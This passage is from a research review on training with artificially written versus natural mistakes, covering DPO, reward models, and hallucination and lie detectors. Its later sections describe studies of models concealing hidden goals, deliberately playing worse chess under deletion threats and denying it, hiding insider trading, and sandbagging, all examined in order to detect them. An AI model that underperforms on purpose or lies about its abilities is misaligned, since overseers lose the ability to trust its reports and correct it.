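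The model might instead have learned a narrow habit of disowning its own answers, in which case it should reject its own wrong answers but not foreign ones. When tested on both kinds, both models rejected 89% of the foreign answers. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model, yet the honesty of the model trained on its own mistakes transferred less.

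Chaurasia and colleagues now hypothesize that the model carries over a habit of giving reports that fit what it would otherwise say or do. Their tests don't rule this out, because even a mistake that GPT-4.1 makes in 13% of attempts is one of its own, whereas a foreign mistake always conflicts with its usual answers. Concealing a goal may be more like giving a foreign answer than making an honest error.

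The experiment covers one model, mostly with one random seed, and the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4.1's internals. It also used supervised training, and the foreign mistakes were existing multiple-choice options rather than bad answers a model wrote on request. But the two training sets differed only in where the wrong answers came from, and the model generalized more narrowly from the more realistic ones.

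### When a model's own failures make poor rejected answers

In *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026), Yang, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around an object the user describes, or to say that the object isn't in the image. They compared their own reinforcement learning method, RC-GRPO, with two versions of DPO.

| Training | Rejected answer if the object is there | Rejected answer if it is absent | Accuracy if there | Accuracy if absent |
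|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| First DPO version | "None" | The correct box from a matching example | 60.9% | 74.8% |
| Second DPO version | The model's own wrong box | The model's own wrong box | 0.6% | 65.8% |

In the second version, the model almost completely lost the ability to locate objects, even though the researchers had intended this version to be the stronger one because it used the model's real errors. They suggest that because every rejected answer was now a box, the model could lower the loss by making all boxes less likely.

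The training pairs make this plausible. In the first version, examples with an object taught the model to prefer a box to "None", and examples without one taught the reverse. In the second version, both answers were boxes when the object was present, so those pairs taught the model which box was better but no longer taught it to prefer a box to "None". But the model trained on the second version also said "None" less often for absent objects than the first model did, so excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation. The researchers don't report checking whether the probability of boxes fell.

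Using a model's own failures as rejected answers can also fail to improve its behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The chosen answers were refusals, and the rejected ones were harmful replies the model had given. Reward accuracy reached nearly 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Two attempts with pairs from other sources also failed. Supervised training on refusals worked, and the final model refused about 97% of 218 harmful requests.

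Menezes and colleagues used sampled negatives and also saw high reward accuracy with unchanged behaviour. This weakens Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the counselling replies hardly changed because the written negatives were off-policy. Menezes and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between ranking two complete answers and choosing the first word of a new one. If a model is very likely to start by complying, DPO can teach it to rank the pair correctly without changing how it begins.

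### An answer that is wrong for one prompt and right for another

DPO can train a model to avoid the useful part of a rejected answer along with the fault, as seems to have happened with persistence in the counselling study. With boundary failures, the model can similarly lose behaviour that is right for other prompts. DPO compares answers to the same prompt, but the training changes a network that handles every prompt. If answers with three bullet points appear in the training data only as rejected answers to users who asked for two, the model may start to avoid writing three even for users who want them.

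*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* describes a method for preventing this. The researchers collected answers from Qwen3-4B that met some, but not all, of a prompt's checkable requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained what was wrong, and Qwen wrote a corrected version. The two answers formed an ordinary preference pair, with the corrected answer chosen over the original.

If the failed answer was coherent, true and complete, Gemini also wrote a new prompt that it would satisfy. The researchers added a second pair in which the two answers swapped places. With $x$ as the original prompt and $x'$ as the new one, the pairs are

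$$x:\ y_{\text{corrected}}\succ y_{\text{failed}},\qquad x':\ y_{\text{failed}}\succ y_{\text{corrected}},$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". In one example, the user asked about the world's largest clock, and Qwen described the world's largest country. The new prompt asks about the country.

The final data contained 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. The researchers tested the implied rewards on 146 new examples. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked 99.3% of them correctly under the original prompt but only 6.8% under the new one. So it had learned to rank the kind of answer rejected in the ordinary pairs lower even where that answer was better. Adding the reversed pairs raised accuracy under the new prompt to 62.3% without lowering it under the original.

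The method also preserved other abilities:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | With reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, first turn | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Following instructions, second turn | 78.1 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| Following instructions, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| Airline customer-service tasks | 36.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Average answer length on a separate instruction test, in tokens | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

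Ordinary pairs helped on the first turn of a conversation but hurt on later turns. They also made answers nearly four times as long, perhaps because a longer answer has more chances to meet every requirement.

Some of the benefit didn't depend on a well-matched prompt. When the researchers attached the new prompts to the wrong pairs, the third-turn score was 68.3, which recovered about two thirds of the loss. But matching mattered for the rankings, where mechanically editing the violated requirements, instead of describing what the answer had achieved, raised the 6.8% to only 32.9%. Duplicating ordinary pairs left it at 6.8%.

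The new preferences are weak, with an average reward gap barely above zero under the new prompts, although the improvement held across three training runs. Most of the reversed pairs concerned format or wording, and the method excludes false or unsafe answers because they should not win under any prompt.

Qwen produced all the failures here itself, so the damage came from training on natural failures. A caricature might do less harm of this kind, because it would be a good answer to hardly any prompt. *Self-Taught Evaluators* uses good answers to related requests as its bad answers. These carry the same risk as boundary failures, but the developer already has the related requests needed for the reversed pairs.

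### Which effects are shown and which are only argued

In experiments, training on mistakes has transferred narrowly whether or not the mistakes were realistic. Models that learned to recognize a program's errors often missed their own. GPT-4.1 learned to confess its own mistakes but still kept its hidden goals. So making the mistakes realistic doesn't reliably broaden what a model learns, at least in supervised training.

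There is good evidence for the style shortcut where Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the pairs, but in safety training it is still only inferred from the classifier and the falling loss. Both cases contrasted the model's own answers with chosen answers from elsewhere.

Models' loss of abilities during training is also well documented, and it too can depend on the chosen answers. *CroCo* trained EuroLLM-9B on answers in seven languages and tested it in three others. Supervised training on translated answers from an existing dataset lowered the scores by 5.2 to 8.2 points. Supervised training on the model's own best answers changed them by at most 0.3 points, and DPO on its own answers raised them by 0.2 to 0.5.

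So far, researchers have only argued, not shown, that written negatives cause such problems *because* the model would never produce them. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) raises the concern that DPO on another model's answers may target mistakes the student never makes. But its proposed remedy, supervised training that first makes the chosen answers more likely, does not change the rejected ones.

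*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) makes a similar argument about medical exam questions. When the rejected answers were wrong options picked at random, Phi-3-mini scored 8 points lower with DPO than with supervised training, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 14 points lower. The researchers think this happened because arbitrary options teach a capable model less than near misses would. But the comparison is between two training methods, not between two kinds of wrong answer, and the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 7 points higher with DPO.

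## Whether judges trained or tested on written failures recognise real ones

Preference pairs also train reward models and AI judges, which score answers but never have to write them. One objection to written negatives is that a model gains little from avoiding answers it would almost never give. This doesn't apply to a judge. Developers train a reward model by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

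which doesn't depend on how likely any language model is to produce either answer. A reward model can learn from a written negative to give invented citations a low score, even if no model would have invented that particular one.

A mismatch can still do harm if the judge learns to spot a tell, meaning a sign that the answer was written to be wrong, instead of the error itself. Suppose 90% of written negatives contain a tell, and the judge catches all of these but only half of the errors without one. It then catches $0.9+0.1\times0.5=95\%$ of new written negatives, but only 50% of natural failures if those have no tells.

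In use, a reward model has to recognise natural failures. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers from the model being trained, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other answers may be misleading.

However, a judge may not need examples from the model it will score. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random bad example a higher score than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on one model's text typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their usual AUROC on another model's text. The probes weren't trained on errors written on request, so this result doesn't show whether such errors would work as well.

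### RLCD's reward models on human-labelled pairs

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD's reward models on 2,000 pairs of model answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the better answer in each pair. These were natural answers, since no model had been told to write a bad one. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the human choice.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
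|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD (contrasting prompts) | 52.4 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| RLAIF (ordinary answers, AI labels) | 35.6 | 45.7 | 60.6 | 66.2 |
| RLAIF with worked examples for the labeller | 40.6 | 57.0 | – | – |

The sizes again refer to the LLaMA model that produced the training data. The reward models themselves were all built from LLaMA-7B.

Guessing gives 50%, and chance can move a score on 2,000 pairs by about two points, so RLCD's 7B harmlessness score is barely distinguishable from guessing. RLAIF's 35.6% is much worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest two possible causes for this. The labelling prompts also encouraged helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness, and a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may pick the more harmful one simply because the prompt contains the word "harmful".

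Poor labels could explain most of RLCD's weak harmlessness result, since only about half of its 7B harmlessness labels appeared correct. A judge trained on labels little better than chance would probably do badly even if the answers were realistic.

With the 30B model, RLCD and RLAIF scored within half a point of each other on helpfulness, although only RLCD's answers came from contrasting prompts. With worked examples, RLAIF scored about one point higher than RLCD on harmlessness. These results show no sign of a large penalty for unrealistic answers, but they can't rule one out. Measuring the penalty would require comparing reward models trained on realistic and unrealistic answers with equally accurate labels.

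*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) compared RLCD's pairs with pairs sampled from the model in training. The researchers trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset and sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the other half. The preference model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the researchers added these pairs to the human-labelled ones. This raised the reward model's accuracy on new human preferences by up to about 2.3%, more than adding RLCD's pairs did. Doubling the human data typically adds about 1%.

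This result favours sampled negatives, but the labels differed again. A model trained on human choices ranked the sampled answers, whereas RLCD's labels came only from the prompts. Different models also wrote RLCD's answers. PaLM 2 wrote the summaries, for example, because the summarization model being trained couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

Training a judge on bad answers written on request can still improve it. "Self-Taught Evaluators" (Wang et al.) reports that this raised a judge's score on RewardBench.

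### Artificial and natural hallucinations

Researchers who build hallucination detectors have compared artificial and natural errors more directly. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov contrast natural and semi-natural tests, which contain real errors, with synthetic ones, whose errors were deliberately inserted or written. They warn that high scores on synthetic tests may not carry over to natural errors, because a detector can detect traces of how the errors were made. They don't check this by running the same detectors on both kinds of test.

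Their review shows why such comparisons need a fixed measure. In one example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence, and on the scoring rule used for each.

Three studies used the same measure for artificial and natural errors. In *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues had professional translators mark hallucinations in machine translations covering 18 language directions. To produce artificial errors, the researchers weakened the part of the translation model that draws on the source sentence, multiplying its output by 0.3. They compared several existing detectors on both sets, including Seq-Logprob, which flags translations that the model gave a low probability, and ALTI, which estimates how much the translation depends on the source.

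In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) gave a model arguments for and against a proposal and had it summarize both sides. The model sometimes added an argument or left one out. The researchers created artificial errors by keeping a correct summary and changing the list of arguments. If they deleted an argument from the list, the summary contained an unsupported argument, and if they added one, the summary omitted it. They trained classifiers only on correct examples and these artificial errors.

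*HalluGen* (2025) is about image restoration, where software reconstructs a picture from imperfect measurements and can add false details. Some of its artificial errors contradict the measurements, and others are consistent with them. Its detector was trained only on artificial examples.

The table shows AUROC for each detector. Dale and colleagues used a version that also takes the severity of errors into account.

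| Study | Detector | Artificial errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale and colleagues | Seq-Logprob | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Dale and colleagues | ALTI | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Chang and colleagues | Classifier for added arguments | 0.977–0.998 | 0.953 |
| Chang and colleagues | Classifier for omitted arguments | 0.986–0.993 | 0.905 |
| *HalluGen* | Classifier for invented details | 0.91 if contradictory, 0.77 if consistent | 0.73 |

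In translation, the detector ALTI beats Seq-Logprob on artificial errors but loses to it on natural ones, so a developer who tested only on artificial errors would pick the wrong detector. The order still reversed when Dale and colleagues matched the two sets by error type, text source and language direction. This is probably because ALTI measures how much a translation depends on the source text, and the researchers had weakened that dependence in the model that produced the artificial errors. That model was damaged rather than told to fail, but a test made of deliberately written bad answers could similarly favour detectors that respond to exaggerated flaws.

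The classifiers of Chang and colleagues did well on real errors without being trained on any. It probably helped that the researchers made the artificial errors by changing only the list of arguments, so the summaries remained the model's ordinary text and contained no telltale signs of editing. Even so, the classifier for omissions ranked about one pair in ten wrongly on natural errors, compared with about one in a hundred on artificial ones.

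The model also made mistakes that adding or deleting whole arguments can't reproduce. For example, it changed "consensus" to "unanimity", or presented an argument for the proposal as one against it. On these cases, AUROC fell to 0.851 for hallucinations and 0.756 for omissions. A simple count of matching words did better on the omissions, at 0.834.

Adding 70 examples with real errors to the original 503 training examples didn't reliably help. AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.956 for clear omissions, but fell from 0.953 to 0.920 for clear hallucinations and from 0.756 to 0.640 for subtler omissions.

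The detector in *HalluGen* may have scored lower on real errors partly because of the kinds of error that occur in real images. It scored 0.77 on artificial errors that were consistent with the measurements, which are harder to detect. If most real errors are also of this kind, the move to real images lowered its score only slightly.

#### When both tests favour the same detector

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, looked for errors in optimization models, which express a problem such as scheduling deliveries as equations and computer code. (They are not the team behind the Bilibili chat model.) Their tests used 484 correct models, 1,266 with one inserted error each, and 6,292 that 13 language models wrote and experts labelled.

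A system of specialized AI judges outperformed a single judge on both inserted errors and natural outputs. On inserted errors, the system's first diagnosis named the right broad category 76.7% of the time, against 72.3% for the single judge. On natural outputs, its F1 score for detecting errors was 0.617, against 0.521. (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.) The two tests measure different things, so the scores don't show how much harder natural errors were.

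The mix of error types may also have differed between inserted and natural errors. Errors in the objective, the quantity to maximize or minimize, make up 18 of the 83 types on the researchers' list but only 92 of the 2,464 category labels for natural errors. A test with equal numbers of every type would therefore contain about six times their natural share. Inserted errors do have the advantage that the researchers know the exact type of each one, so they could check how often a system named it correctly. The better system named the specific type correctly only 40.3% of the time.

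### Shortcuts that a good score can hide

A detector can do well on real errors and still rely on a telltale cue. *Lost in Speech* (2026) describes detectors trained to separate truthful articles from hallucinated versions written by a language model. The detectors did at least as well on real false articles written by people as on the artificial ones. One detector's F1 score in Russian was 0.819 on real articles and 0.786 on artificial ones.

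The researchers then had Gemini rewrite 290 truthful articles without changing any facts. The same detector had flagged 35.2% of the originals as false, but it flagged all the rewrites. It had apparently learned to treat machine-written text as false, which would make it useless for judging a chatbot, whose answers are all machine-written. The real false articles couldn't expose this shortcut because people had written them, so finding it required truthful text written by a machine. A second detector flagged 58.6% of the truthful rewrites and 89.3% of the artificial falsehoods, so it still responded to whether the text was true.

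*HalluPeer* (2026) reports that a detector trained on errors inserted into scientific peer reviews found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews. This is good evidence that training on artificial errors can carry over to real ones, though the sample is small. A detector that misses one real error in seven would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. The detector's false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of the reviews it flagged contained a real error.

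The researchers also tested the detectors on errors inserted by two other language models, and performance hardly changed. This suggests that the detectors hadn't simply learned one model's style. But all three models followed the same instructions, so the detectors could still be relying on patterns that those instructions produce.

### A lie detector trained on a model's own lies

Earlier lie detectors often failed on new kinds of lie. One suspected reason was that they had trained on lies the model wouldn't have told, which may have taught them the wrong features. If so, training on examples from the model itself should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog.

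The researchers asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed. They then asked again under pressure, for example by giving it a role to play or threatening to shut it down. In one case, the prompt told the model that it would be deleted if its chess rating rose too high. The model chose a worse move and stuck to it when asked whether it could have done better. They treated an answer under pressure as a possible lie if it contradicted the model's earlier belief, and GPT-5 reviewed each possible lie with access to the correct answer. They ended up with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

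Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. They used half of the lie types for training and kept the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. That was barely better than asking a Gemma model without this training. A much larger Qwen model scored 0.98 to 0.99 without training for the task.

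Training on the model's own lies therefore wasn't enough to make the detectors generalize, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. The detectors did best on new lies that looked like the ones in training. Training on cases where the model falsely denied being able to do a task with text-based pictures helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

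Hopkins and colleagues report no comparison with a detector trained only on lies from other sources, so the experiment can't show whether realistic lies helped. The lies were also less natural than the term "on-policy" suggests, because the researchers used pressure to provoke them. The labels were another problem, since GPT-5's review changed about 25% of them overall and 46% of those for one type of lie.

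A model may also be unable to report why it gave an answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the model that a star marks the correct option. It then picked a wrong option that had a star and didn't mention the star in its explanation. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may not have access to the real cause of its choice, in which case training it to confess can't work. This fits their finding that untrained models detected lies better when asked about another AI's conversation.

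Other evidence suggests that lies told on instruction can train a good detector. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes probes for Llama-3.3-70B, some trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and others on simple role-play. In more realistic tests, such as one where the model concealed insider trading, AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The probes read the model's activations, whereas Hopkins and colleagues trained models to give an answer, so the method may explain some of the difference in results.

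According to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, deception probes rely heavily on surface features of their training data, even though the same activations contain more abstract features that transfer better. Restricting probes to the features that seemed likely to transfer closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a test of deliberate underperformance.

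*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on natural, incentivized, instructed and off-policy examples. Probes for behaviour evident in the text generalised well, but those for deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance often failed in new settings. Written failures may therefore be safer for training a judge to spot a missing argument than to spot a lie, because the same words can be honest or deceptive depending on what the model believes.

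### Testing a judge on natural failures

To measure how well a judge recognises natural failures, developers need a separate test set of natural failures and good answers, collected under ordinary prompts from the model the judge will score. They can't estimate the judge's score on natural failures from its score on written ones, even with a fixed correction, because it can be higher or lower, as the results for the two translation detectors show.

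Collecting only failures that someone has already noticed can make the test too easy. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers used bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT and natural bugs that human raters had caught earlier. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021), by contrast, real bugs were significantly harder for trained detectors to find than randomly inserted ones. The result can therefore depend as much on how testers choose the natural failures as on how they make the artificial ones.

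A random sample of answers avoids this problem but takes more work, especially if failures are rare. With 100 natural failures, a developer can estimate the share a judge catches to within about 10 percentage points. The developer also needs the good answers in the sample to measure how often the judge raises false alarms.

The test set also goes out of date as the model changes. Training against a judge removes failures the judge scores low, but can leave or even encourage those it scores high. A judge that caught 90% of failures before training may catch far fewer of those that remain, so the developer has to sample the model again to update the test set.
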